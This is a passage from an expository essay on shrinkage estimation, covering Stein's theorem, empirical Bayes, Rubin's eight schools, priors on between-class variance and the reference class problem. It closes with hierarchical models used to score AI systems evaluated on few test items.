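Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinkage is likely to reduce accuracy unless the analyst has reliable prior information, but their proof doesn't establish this. The guarantee holds for any target chosen in advance, however poor. It can also hold for a target taken from the data, such as the average of all the measurements when there are four or more quantities. Vassend and colleagues give what seems a better explanation, that the target has to stay relatively stable from one possible data set to another. A random point near X fails this condition because it moves with X, whereas the average of many measurements stays relatively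 stable.

If an insurer looks at the drivers' records before choosing the broad class to shrink the estimates toward, the theorem no longer guarantees that the shrunken estimates will be more accurate overall than the raw ones. Whether they are less accurate depends on how the insurer chooses the class.

### Whether the goal changes the estimate

Vassend and colleagues use the difference between total and individual error to argue that the estimate someone should use depends on their goals as well as on the evidence. They imagine two people with the same data and background knowledge. Ms. Multi-Tasker wants the lowest expected total error over three estimation problems, while Mr. One-at-a-Timer wants the lowest expected error on each problem separately. On their reading of Stein, she should shrink her estimates and he should use the raw measurements. Their view, which they call "holistic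 pragmatism", is that whether to minimise error over a whole problem or within each of its parts is a pragmatic decision.

Vassend and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem alone doesn't imply that shrinkage is better, even for Ms. Multi-Tasker. That conclusion also requires the premise that an estimator is better than any estimator it dominates. Some statisticians reject this premise because it favours biased estimators over unbiased ones. They reply that data are always finite, so it is reasonable to prefer a lower expected error to a guarantee of being right on average. That reply seems sound for anyone who cares about the total error.

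The conflict with Bayesian reasoning is harder to settle. Suppose a Bayesian believes that the quantities are unrelated, so that learning one would tell her nothing about another. Her expected total loss is the sum of her expected losses for each quantity. She minimises each of these with the posterior mean for that quantity, which depends only on that quantity's data. Her estimates are therefore the same whether she cares about the total or about one quantity. To shrink unrelated quantities toward a common point, she would have to use a prior that she doesn't believe. Under holistic pragmatism, she would also have to change her estimates without any new evidence if she stopped caring about individual errors and started caring about the total. Vassend and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They think a Bayesian should either reject Stein's result as a guide or stop treating the probabilities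 she uses as degrees of belief.

The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because few Bayesians would use the raw measurements, X. Efron points out that the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total error than X under any prior distribution. A Bayesian with an ordinary prior, whose probabilities add up to 1, can agree with this and still do better with her own posterior means, even if her prior treats the quantities as unrelated. She would arrive at X only with a flat prior, spread evenly over all numbers. Efron shows that a flat prior is far from neutral when there are several quantities. It implies that, whatever the measurements are, the true values probably lie farther than the measurements do from zero or any other chosen point. In the two-level model, a flat prior corresponds to an infinite between-class variance, which is also the assumption behind the narrowest-class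 rule.

### When only one case matters

A resident of a small county has no reason to care about the total error over all counties, so the theorem does not directly help them. Stein wrote that if only one true value is of interest, the presence of other unknown values "cannot make our task any easier".

No estimator of θ₁ can dominate X₁, even if it uses all the measurements. Suppose one did. If the other true values are fixed at any numbers, the other measurements are random numbers with a known distribution that doesn't depend on θ₁. Averaging the estimator over them can't increase its expected squared error, so the result would be an estimator that uses X₁ alone and dominates it. This is impossible because X₁ is admissible when p = 1.

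But this doesn't show that Mr. One-at-a-Timer should use the raw measurement, as his creators have him do. Admissibility is a weak property. Always guessing 7 is admissible too, because no other rule does as well when the true value is 7. Half of X₁ is also admissible. Its expected squared error is 1/4 + θ₁²/4, so it beats X₁ only if the true value lies within about 1.73 standard errors of zero. Choosing between the two estimates requires some idea of where θ₁ lies, which the theorem doesn't provide.

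Vassend and colleagues come close to this position later in their paper. They say one objectively ought to shrink if doing so lowers the total error without appreciably raising the error of any individual estimate, and that this happens when the true values are similar enough. Their example is average height in the countries of northern Europe, where background knowledge suggests the averages are close. This is a reason to shrink even if one cares only about Norway. But it depends on the belief that the countries resemble one another, and the two-level model already justified shrinkage on that basis without Stein's theorem.

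A person with a single case can also use the theorem if she regards her case as equally likely to be any of the p cases on the list. Her expected squared error is then the total divided by p, and the theorem guarantees that shrinkage reduces it. In the simulation with ten quantities, someone who knew only that hers was one of the ten would expect a squared error of 0.81 with shrinkage and 1.01 without it, but someone who knew that hers was the tenth would expect 2.04 with shrinkage and 1.08 without it. Treating her case as a random member of the list means choosing a reference class for it, and Stein's theorem doesn't determine that choice.

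## Learning the weights from the data: empirical Bayes

Whitney's committee set its credibility constant by judgment, and Bühlmann had no method for estimating the two variances behind it. An analyst with data on many classes can estimate both. The class averages vary more than sampling noise alone would explain, and the excess is an estimate of the between-class variance τ². Statisticians call this empirical Bayes because it applies Bayes' theorem with a prior estimated from the classes.

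### The excess spread

In the two-level model, the spread of the true values and the sampling error both move a class average x̄_j away from μ. They are unrelated, so their variances add:

x̄_j ~ N(μ, τ² + σ²/n)

The unobserved true values no longer appear. If the classes have samples of equal size, the mean of their averages estimates μ, and the variance of their averages, s², estimates τ² + σ²/n. The scatter of cases within classes gives σ², so the analyst can subtract the noise:

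τ̂² = s² − σ²/n

ŵ = 1 − (σ²/n)/s²

The insurer with twelve young sports-car drivers needed to know how much true claim rates vary between car models. Suppose it has records of twelve young drivers for each of several hundred models, with an overall claim rate of 10 per cent. If every model had the same true rate, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 9.9 points, the true rates have a standard deviation of about five points. This is the spread that gave the earlier estimate of about 14 per cent for the sports car's drivers.

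This method requires many models. With only twenty, the observed standard deviation would vary by about 1.4 points by chance, so the insurer could not tell a standard deviation of 9.9 from one of 8.7.

The James–Stein formula estimates the weight in the same way. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, take p measurements with error variance 1 and let S be the sum of their squared distances from fixed targets. If the true values vary around the targets with variance τ², S is 1 + τ² times a chi-square variable with p degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of such a variable has mean 1/(p − 2), so (p − 2)/S has expected value 1/(1 + τ²). The two-level model puts a weight of 1/(1 + τ²) on the target, and James and Stein use (p − 2)/S in its place. For shrinkage toward the average of the measurements, *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* gives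 the weight on each measurement as one minus the ratio of the noise variance to the observed spread, where the spread is the sum of squared distances from the average divided by p − 3.

The averages sometimes vary less than expected from noise alone, which makes the estimate of τ² negative. Setting the estimate to zero gives the positive-part version of the formula.

According to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, having to estimate τ² rather than knowing it multiplies the expected error by 1 + 2/(pτ²) when the targets are fixed, where p is the number of classes. With τ² = 1, the error increases by 20 per cent for ten classes and 2 per cent for a hundred.

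When samples differ in size, the classes share one τ² but each gets its own weight. Efron and Morris apply this to toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, using blood tests from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. For each city, they measure how far the number of infections is above or below the number expected from its residents' ages. They estimate that the true figures vary with a standard deviation of about 11 per cent. The city with the highest raw figure was 29 per cent above expectation, but its standard error was 30 points. Shrinkage reduces its estimate to 3.5 per cent and moves the city from first to twelfth. The next city, at 21 per cent with a standard error of 4 points, falls only to 19 per cent.

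### Robbins's formula

The normal model describes the prior distribution with two numbers, μ and τ². In *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956), Herbert Robbins showed that for some kinds of data the analyst needn't assume a shape for the prior. In 1950 he had introduced the study of many independent decision problems taken together, according to Zhang's *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods* (2003).

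His best-known formula concerns Poisson counts. Suppose each policyholder has a personal claim rate λ, and the number of claims x in a year follows a Poisson distribution with that mean. The probability of x claims is p(x|λ) = e^(−λ)λ^x/x!. If g(λ) is the distribution of rates among policyholders, the posterior mean for someone with x claims is

E[λ|x] = ∫ λ·p(x|λ)·g(λ) dλ / ∫ p(x|λ)·g(λ) dλ

The denominator is f(x), the share of all policyholders who make x claims. In the numerator, λ·p(x|λ) equals (x + 1)·p(x + 1|λ), because multiplying by λ raises the power by one and the factor x + 1 corrects the factorial. The numerator is therefore (x + 1)·f(x + 1), and

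E[λ|x] = (x + 1)·f(x + 1)/f(x)

The formula no longer contains the unknown distribution g, and the insurer can estimate f by counting policyholders. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes* does this for 9,461 customers of a European car insurer and also fits a Gamma prior to the same counts.

| Claims this year | Policyholders | Expected claims next year, Robbins | Expected claims next year, Gamma prior |
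|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,840 | 0.168 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 1,317 | 0.363 | 0.398 |
| 2 | 239 | 0.527 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 42 | 1.33 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 14 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.57 |
| 7 | 1 | | |

If we forecast from each customer's own record, we would expect zero claims from the 7,840 people who made none. Robbins's formula gives them 1,317/7,840, or 0.168 claims each. For those with one claim, it gives 2 × 239/1,317, or 0.363, far below one.

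The formula is unreliable for claim counts that few customers reached. Four people made five claims and four made six, so the forecast after five claims is 6 × 4/4 = 6, which is higher than the forecast after six. The forecasts in the Gamma column avoid this problem because they are based on a prior with an assumed smooth shape. They rise by about 0.23 for each extra claim. This is the credibility formula again, with a weight of 0.23 on the customer's own year and 0.77 on the overall average of 0.214 claims.

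The excess spread in the claim counts gives a rough check on that weight. The counts have a variance of 0.289. Poisson noise accounts for 0.214 of this, because the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. The remaining 0.075 is an estimate of τ², so the weight is 0.075/0.289 = 0.26.

### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris wanted to know whether the gains were large enough to matter in practice. The statistician John Tukey had said at a 1972 meeting that the gains would not exceed ten per cent. To test this, Efron and Morris needed a problem in which the true values later became known, and one of their choices was baseball batting averages. A player's batting average is his hits divided by his official times at bat. They took 18 major league players' averages after 45 at-bats in the 1970 season and used them to predict each player's average over the rest of the season, typically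 a few hundred more at-bats.

The formula requires equal sampling variances, so every player had to have the same number of at-bats. Efron and Morris also wanted one unusually good hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be unfavourable to the method. They chose Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, who had 45 at-bats and a .400 average by 26 April. The other 17 players were everyone else the *New York Times* listed with 45 at-bats on that date or a week later.

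The calculation is short on the ordinary scale of batting averages, which *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* uses. The common average of the 18 players was .265, so the sampling variance of one average is 0.265 × 0.735/45, or 0.00433. The squared deviations of the 18 averages from .265 add up to 0.0824. With p − 3 = 15, the weight on a player's own average is

w = 1 − 15 × 0.00433/0.0824 = 0.212

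For Clemente this gives .265 + 0.212 × (.400 − .265), or .294. With this weight, the common average counts as much as about 167 at-bats, nearly four times as many as each player had.

Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season. Over all 18 players, the total squared error was about 0.076 for the early averages and 0.021 for the shrunken ones, a reduction of 72 per cent. Efron and Morris did the original calculation on a transformed scale that gives every average a sampling variance of about 1. On that scale, the weight was 0.209 and the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01. The rest-of-season averages are also noisy measures of ability, which adds to the error of both methods. Efron and Morris note that allowing for this noise would make shrinkage look even better.

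The choice of weight explains less of the improvement than these totals suggest. Predicting .265 for every player would have given a total squared error of about 0.024, so most of the gain came from not relying on each player's 45 at-bats. The small further gain from blending came from Clemente. For the other 17 players, the common average did slightly better than the shrunken estimates, with an error of 0.018 compared with 0.019. Still, the analyst could not have known in April that complete pooling would do so well, and the formula came close to it using only the early averages.

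### Clemente and the cap on movement

Clemente's early average was 54 points (thousandths) too high as a forecast, and the shrunken estimate was 52 points too low, so shrinkage barely changed the size of the error. The objection is that the shrunken estimate's error was foreseeable, because baseball fans knew that Clemente was an exceptional hitter and the formula pulled his estimate most of the way toward those of players who weren't. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* suggests that separate estimates remain popular because people want to protect individuals from "the tyranny of the majority".

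The error is partly due to information the analyst left out. The model treats the players as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their 45 at-bats, we have no reason to expect more from one than from another. But Clemente's earlier seasons were a reason to expect more from him, and an analyst who remembered them could have used them to set a higher target for him. This doesn't help with exceptions that nobody knows about beforehand.

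The limited-translation rule protects such cases by capping how far any estimate may move, and Efron and Morris calculated how much of the benefit of shrinkage it gives up. For 18 classes, full shrinkage can give a single class an expected squared error as high as 4.60, compared with 1 for its raw average. A cap of 0.68 standard errors lowers this maximum to 1.52 and keeps 80 per cent of the expected reduction in error from full shrinkage, while a looser cap keeps 90 per cent. The table gives the results for the three highest and two lowest early averages, with the total error for all 18 players on the transformed scale.

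| Player | First 45 at-bats | Full shrinkage | Looser cap | Tighter cap | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .334 | .351 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .313 | .329 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .292 | .308 | .276 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .233 | .218 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .208 | .194 | .200 |
| Total squared error, all 18 | 17.56 | 5.01 | 4.49 | 5.83 | |

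(Clemente's fully shrunken estimate is .290 here because of the transformed scale.)

The tighter cap brings Clemente's estimate within five points of his later average and helps with Alvis, who really was a weak hitter that year. It makes the estimates for the other three worse. Thurman Munson started badly and then hit .316, so even full shrinkage left his estimate too low. The cap applies equally to a player with rare ability and a player with rare luck, because their early averages look alike.

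In these data the looser cap beat full shrinkage outright, but one should not expect this in general. Efron and Morris included Clemente because he was exceptional, and a cap tends to look good in a sample with an outlier chosen in advance. For an analyst who cares mainly about total error, the only reason to accept a cap is to protect individual cases from large errors. The tighter cap cuts the largest possible expected error by two-thirds and gives up a fifth of the expected savings, which seems a modest loss in exchange.

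### Predictions as the target

Each class can have its own target. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the example of 157 healthy volunteers whose kidney function doctors had scored. Function declines with age, so it makes sense to shrink each score toward a regression line's value for the volunteer's age. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the line's value at that age is −1.46. The squared distances of all the scores from the line add up to 503. If the noise variance is 1, that total implies a weight of 0.70 on the volunteer's own score and an estimate of about −0.45.

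*Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses a machine-learning model's predictions as the targets. The method is meant for many groups in which correct labels are scarce but predictions are easy to get. In one test, the groups are 200 Amazon products, and the aim is to estimate each product's average star rating. The analyst sees the stars for a fifth of the reviews and has a language model's guess, based on the text, for all of them.

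The method first corrects each product's labelled average:

Ȳ + λ(Z̃ − Z̄)

Here Ȳ is the average of the known ratings, Z̄ is the average prediction for the same reviews, and Z̃ is the average prediction for the unlabelled reviews. If Z̄ is higher than Z̃, the labelled reviews are probably a favourable sample, and the correction lowers their average. The correction is zero on average, so it adds no bias. The analyst chooses λ separately for each product to minimise the variance.

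The method then shrinks the corrected average toward Z̃, with a weight of ω/(ω + σ̃²) on the corrected average, where σ̃² is its variance. The number ω is the same for all products and has the role of τ². It reflects how far the true averages typically lie from the predicted ones. To choose it, Li and Ignatiadis minimise an estimate of the total error that they can calculate without knowing the true averages. For a blend with weight c on the corrected average X and 1 − c on the prediction Y, the estimated squared error is

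(2c − 1)σ̃² + 2(1 − c)γ + (1 − c)²(X − Y)²

The term γ is the covariance between X and Y, which arises because both use the unlabelled predictions. If γ is zero and all groups have the same σ̃², the best weight on the prediction is σ̃² divided by the average squared gap between X and Y. This is the James–Stein weight with p in place of p − 2.

Li and Ignatiadis tested the method on the Amazon reviews with two versions of the language model BERT, one tuned on reviews of other products. They also estimated the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxy images. The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 200 random choices of which items had labels.

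| Estimate | Amazon, untuned model | Amazon, tuned model | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled average | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Average prediction | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Corrected labelled average | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Corrected average, shrunk toward the mean of all groups | 9.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 |
| Corrected average, shrunk toward the prediction | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

With the tuned model, shrinking toward the mean of all products barely reduces the error, while shrinking toward each product's own prediction nearly halves it. The untuned model's predictions are less accurate than the labelled averages, but shrinking toward them still helps a little, because the large gaps between X and Y make ω large, which keeps the shrinkage small. For the galaxies, the correction accounts for most of the improvement.

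As with Stein's theorem, the method reduces total error but can make individual estimates worse. Even with the tuned model, the estimate was less accurate than the labelled average for about one product in five. Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of groups grows, the method does at least as well as either the corrected averages or the predictions alone. The proof doesn't require normal data, but it assumes the variances within groups are known, and in the experiments they had to be estimated from the labelled samples. The Amazon products had roughly 40 or more labelled reviews each, so those results are weak evidence about groups with only a handful of labels, where the variance estimates would be poor and shrinkage would matter most.

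## Hierarchical Bayes and the choice of what to pool

Empirical Bayes uses its estimate of the between-class variance τ² as if it were the true value. This does little harm with hundreds of classes, but with few classes the estimate is often far off and can be zero. Suppose the true τ² equals the sampling variance of each class average, so that the right weight w on a class's own average is one half. The excess-spread formula then gives zero or a negative number about 4 per cent of the time with twenty classes, 16 per cent with eight, and 32 per cent with four. An analyst who then treats τ² as exactly zero gives every class the same estimate and reports a margin of error that assumes the classes don't differ.

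Hierarchical Bayes gives μ and τ prior distributions and averages over the values that remain plausible given the data. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI systems score short written answers, refits its main model this way because it has few groups of studies, and variance estimates stuck at zero would have made its conclusions overconfident.

### Rubin's eight schools

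The standard example comes from Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981). Eight American schools each ran a randomized experiment on special coaching for the SAT, a college admission test. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) explains that each school's estimate is the effect of coaching on the verbal score, adjusted by regression for students' scores on a preliminary test. Rubin wanted a better estimate for every school, including the one with the largest observed effect.

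The table gives the effects and standard errors in points, rounded as textbooks usually give them. The next four columns show the shrunken estimates for fixed values of τ, and the last column shows the estimates averaged over τ with a uniform prior.

| School | Observed effect | Standard error | τ = 0 | τ = 5 | τ = 10 | τ = 20 | Averaged over τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 11.4 |
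| B | 8 | 10 | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 10.7 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 8.5 |

The observed effects have a variance of 109. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of about 166, the average of the squared standard errors, so the estimate of τ² is negative and empirical Bayes sets it to zero. Every school then gets the pooled estimate, a precision-weighted average of 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1.

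Both extremes are hard to believe. Taken alone, School A's data imply an even chance that coaching there raises scores by more than 28 points, although no other school's estimate came close to that. Complete pooling puts the chance of such an effect at about one in three million and implies that coaching works exactly as well in School A as in School C. The eight results are compatible with equal effects, but also with effects that differ by ten points or more.

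For a fixed τ, each school's estimate gives weight τ²/(τ² + σ_j²) to its own result, where σ_j is its standard error, and the remaining weight to μ̂. This is the average of all eight effects, with weights proportional to 1/(σ_j² + τ²). Schools A and G have very different observed effects, but at τ = 5 both estimates are 9.9 because A's larger effect has a larger standard error.

Bayes' theorem then says how plausible each τ is:

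p(τ | data) ∝ p(τ) · √V · ∏_j (σ_j² + τ²)^(−1/2) · exp(−(y_j − μ̂)² / (2(σ_j² + τ²)))

Here y_j is a school's observed effect, p(τ) is the prior, and V is one divided by the sum of the weights 1/(σ_j² + τ²). The factor √V comes from averaging over μ, which has a flat prior. With a uniform prior on τ, the posterior density is highest at zero and falls to 40 per cent of that height at τ = 10 and 5 per cent at τ = 20. About half of the probability lies above τ = 5 and a fifth above τ = 10.

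Averaging over these values raises the estimate for School A from 7.7 to 11.4. Its standard deviation rises more, from 4.1 to about 8, because it reflects our uncertainty about τ as well as about School A at each τ.

### Priors on τ

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, points out that data can never rule out a between-class variance of zero, because the likelihood levels off at a positive value as τ approaches zero. This makes a uniform prior on log τ unsuitable, although it may seem natural for a positive quantity. The prior puts infinite mass near zero, and the data can't remove it.

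The inverse-gamma(ε, ε) prior on τ², once a common default, is close to this one when ε is small. In Gelman's analysis of the eight schools, ε = 0.001 produces a sharp peak near zero. With ε = 1, the posterior for τ largely reproduces the prior, which is concentrated between 0.5 and 5. The school estimates then shrink more than they do under a uniform prior. Both priors are informative, although users meant them to be uninformative.

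Large values of τ also cause a problem. With J classes, the likelihood falls off like 1/τ^(J−1) for large τ, so a uniform prior on τ gives a usable posterior only if J is at least three. With one or two classes, the result amounts to an infinite τ and no shrinkage. Gelman notes that this agrees with Stein's result that raw measurements are admissible for fewer than three quantities, but finds it awkward that the data do not affect the outcome.

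Three classes are only just enough for a uniform prior on τ. When Gelman refits the model to the first three schools, this prior leaves a long tail of implausibly large values of τ, which causes too little shrinkage. He replaces it with a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(τ² + 25²), which falls slowly over plausible values and removes much of the tail. He recommends starting with a uniform prior on τ unless there are fewer than about five classes, and using the half-Cauchy or a related distribution when more prior information is needed.

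Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default where a proper prior is necessary. A 2018 post on Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, instead favoured a half-normal prior with scale 1. For analysts who want a single best estimate of τ, the post also describes priors with zero density at τ = 0, which allow the estimate to be small but not zero.

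A prior on τ brings back some of the judgment that estimating τ² from the data had removed. The prior has little effect on the estimates when there are many classes, but with only three it can change them, so a sensible analyst would then report the estimates under more than one prior.

### What exchangeability assumes

All of this treats the schools' true effects as draws from one distribution. As with the baseball players, the justification is exchangeability, which means that the analyst's joint probability distribution for the true effects stays the same however the schools' labels are permuted.

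Schools we judge exchangeable may differ enormously, as long as we can't say in advance which ones will be high. A theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this judgment to the model. If a sequence of quantities is exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, it behaves like independent draws from a single unknown distribution. We can therefore learn something about that distribution, and so about School A, from School B's results. If we already knew μ and τ, School B's results would add no information about School A. If we care about School A in particular, and not only about the total error, the case for pooling depends on exchangeability.

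Exchangeability also depends on what the analyst knows. Suppose we learned that School A's course lasted twice as long as the others. Its label would then carry information, and we could no longer swap it with School C's. We could still use the other schools by adding course length x_j to the model:

θ_j ~ N(a + b·x_j, τ²)

The schools are now conditionally exchangeable, which means we have no reason to treat them differently once we have allowed for course length. Each estimate moves toward the regression line's value for that school, as the kidney scores moved toward the value for each volunteer's age. The variance τ² now measures only the differences between schools that course length does not explain. If course length explains most of the differences, τ² is small and the estimates lie close to the line. But we also have to estimate b, and eight schools provide little information about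 it. Gelman warns that when a model includes such predictors, three classes may no longer be enough to estimate τ with an uninformative prior.

### Classes that differ in kind

A normal prior assumes that true values cluster around one centre, which may be wrong if the classes are of different kinds. In an invented example of twenty hospitals, eighteen are general hospitals with complication rates averaging 5 per cent, and two are specialist hospitals that take the hardest cases and average 11 per cent. Within each kind, true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Each hospital's observed rate has a standard error of two percentage points.

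An analyst who ignores the difference between general and specialist hospitals would find a mean of 5.6 per cent and a τ² of 4.24, which give a weight of 0.51 on a hospital's own rate. Taking the mean and variance as known, the expected squared error over all twenty hospitals falls from 4 to 2.1. It falls to 1.4 for the general hospitals but rises to 8.2 for the specialists. A specialist hospital with a true rate of 11 per cent gets an estimate of about 8.4 per cent on average.

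If nobody has recorded which hospitals are specialists, the analyst can use a mixture prior, such as a 90 per cent chance of the general distribution and a 10 per cent chance of the specialist one, and update these chances with the observed rate. A hospital with an observed rate of 11 per cent has about an 80 per cent chance of being a specialist, and its estimate is about 10 per cent. An observed rate of 8 per cent is equally likely under both distributions, so the chance of a specialist stays at 10 per cent and the estimate is 6.1 per cent. The single normal prior gives 6.8 per cent, so the mixture underestimates the rate of a specialist hospital with a lucky year by even more.

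Another option is a heavy-tailed prior, such as a Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values without describing a separate group. Under a normal prior, the estimate moves towards the centre by an amount proportional to the observation's distance from it. Under a heavy-tailed prior, that movement eventually gets smaller as the distance grows. If an observation lies 20 points from the centre with a standard error of two points, a normal prior with standard deviation 1 moves the estimate 16 points towards the centre. A Student-t prior with scale 1 and four degrees of freedom moves it about one point. Like the cap in the limited-translation rule, a heavy-tailed prior protects extreme cases, but it does much less for a class that is only moderately unusual.

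### The reference class problem, one level up

The hospitals illustrate what seems to be the most serious objection to hierarchical Bayes. It requires choosing which classes to pool, just as the narrowest-class rule required choosing a reference class for the individual, so the reference class problem recurs one level up. The insurer could pool its sports car with all other models driven by people under twenty-five, with other sports cars, or with other models from the same manufacturer. Each pool has its own μ and τ², and the formula for w divides the weight within a pool without determining which pool to use.

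A narrower pool also brings back the original trade-off. Its members may resemble the sports car more closely, but there are fewer of them, so μ and τ² are harder to estimate. In Rubin's data, the pooled average is 7.7 points over all eight schools and 10.5 over the first three, so the choice of pool changes the value School A moves toward. The first three schools alone also provide very little information about τ.

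The obvious first reply is to use covariates. If someone has recorded which hospitals are specialists, we can shrink the two specialists toward each other instead of toward the majority. Their expected squared error would then be 2.4 if we already knew how much specialist hospitals vary, but we can't learn that from two hospitals. Someone also has to know that specialisation matters, and as Venn saw, there is no end to the properties we could record.

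Defenders can also point out that the model estimates τ² from the data, so pooling classes that don't resemble one another raises the estimate and weakens shrinkage. This protects the specialist hospitals, whose expected squared error would be about 19 instead of 8.2 if the analyst kept the general hospitals' variance of 1. But a single τ² is a compromise across the whole pool. It makes the specialists' estimates less accurate than their raw rates and shrinks the general hospitals' rates too little.

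Model checks might reveal the problem. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst simulates new data from the fitted model and sees whether the real data look unusual beside them. *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026) applies such checks to the eight schools, along with a measure of how strongly each school is pooled. But these checks can easily miss a small group. A typical specialist hospital lies only 1.9 standard deviations from the overall mean, and under a normal model about one hospital in twenty would be at least that far out.

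An analyst can also compare how well different models predict data left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this in a trial comparing novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet. It fitted models with separate effects for five tasks and models with partially pooled effects, and chose a pooled model by leave-one-out cross-validation. This is better than assuming the tasks belong together. Still, cross-validation scores average over all observations, so a gain on four similar tasks could hide a loss on the fifth.

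These replies reduce the damage from a poor pool but don't determine which pool is right. The main advantage of hierarchical Bayes here may be that the choice matters less as data accumulate. If each hospital had four times as many patients, the error of the specialists' pooled estimates would exceed that of their raw rates by 0.75 instead of 4.2. With few data, the pool largely determines the estimate, and a small class that nobody has recognised as different is at the greatest risk of a poor estimate.

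### Testing AI systems with few items

People who test AI systems now face this problem regularly. A single task in some AI agent tests can cost hundreds of dollars, so evaluators often have few attempts at each one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, models the results as a hierarchy. Attempts belong to test items, items to subdomains, subdomains to domains such as coding, and domains to AI models. Estimates at each level shrink toward the estimate for the level above, on the log-odds scale.

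Their first examples test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks (257 and 1,000 items) and two reasoning benchmarks (3,270 and 3,498 items). With samples this large, pooling hardly changes the domain estimates. The 95 per cent interval for Claude's coding accuracy runs from 0.44 to 0.49, and a conventional interval from the same counts would be nearly identical. The overall score does change, because 84 per cent of the items are reasoning items and they pull the raw average up to about 0.78. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between Claude's coding accuracy of 0.47 and its reasoning accuracy of 0.84.

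Luettgau and colleagues intend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior on τ, the standard deviation between domains, would matter much more. In these examples, that prior is half-normal with scale 0.1 in log-odds. If τ were 0.1, a domain with 20 items and an accuracy near 50 per cent would get a weight of only about 5 per cent on its own results. The samples in these examples are large enough to outweigh the prior, but using the same prior in a small evaluation would pool the domains almost completely.

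Another example uses GAIA, a test of AI agents with 165 tasks. Luettgau and colleagues collected 11,650 attempts from four AI models, with about ten repeats per task for each model and setting. Most tasks had a success rate of either 0 or 1, so a distribution with a single peak would fit them badly. Their statistical model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution that can concentrate near both 0 and 1, and includes task difficulty and reasoning effort as predictors. However, it gives the easy, medium and hard levels an exchangeable prior, which ignores their known order.

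In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) uses a similar hierarchy to decide when an evaluation has enough data. His software, optstop, also from the Institute, stops testing an item or group of items once the interval for its score is narrow enough or has stopped narrowing. He tried it on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. It would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the attempts and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

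The method assumes that observations within a group are exchangeable. If they aren't, for example because a task mixes easy and hard items, Pilditch recommends finer groups. He adds that finer groups need more observations, while coarser ones may hide differences in performance, the same dilemma the insurer faces. In simulations with moderate differences between items, 94 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time.

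Pilditch's own validation also depends on a choice of pool. Analyzed separately, three of the nine combinations were inconclusive about whether early stopping had changed the scores, and two of these used pass-or-fail scoring. He treats all three as resolved by a hierarchical analysis that shrinks them toward the other results. This is reasonable if early stopping affects pass-or-fail scores in much the same way as the other kinds. But pass-or-fail scores carry the least information per attempt, and a reader might want that similarity tested. If the margin for equivalence is widened to match the precision the software aims for, both pass-or-fail results fall within it without pooling.

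Other evaluators choose differently what to pool. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) pools information across subdomains within a domain but treats the domains as independent. *DEPART* (2026) studies differences between languages, where many language-benchmark pairs have only one trial. It pools across languages, benchmarks and AI models at once, because each language appears under every model and benchmark.

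*BayesAME* (2026) builds a prior for a new AI model from the scores of reference models, and it links test items more strongly when those models performed similarly on them. The analyst can also give more weight to reference models that resemble the new one. This replaces a yes-or-no decision about what belongs in the reference class with a measure of similarity, which the analyst still has to choose.

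Some evaluators report nothing rather than pool. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a software package that gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, a cut-off much like New Mexico's.

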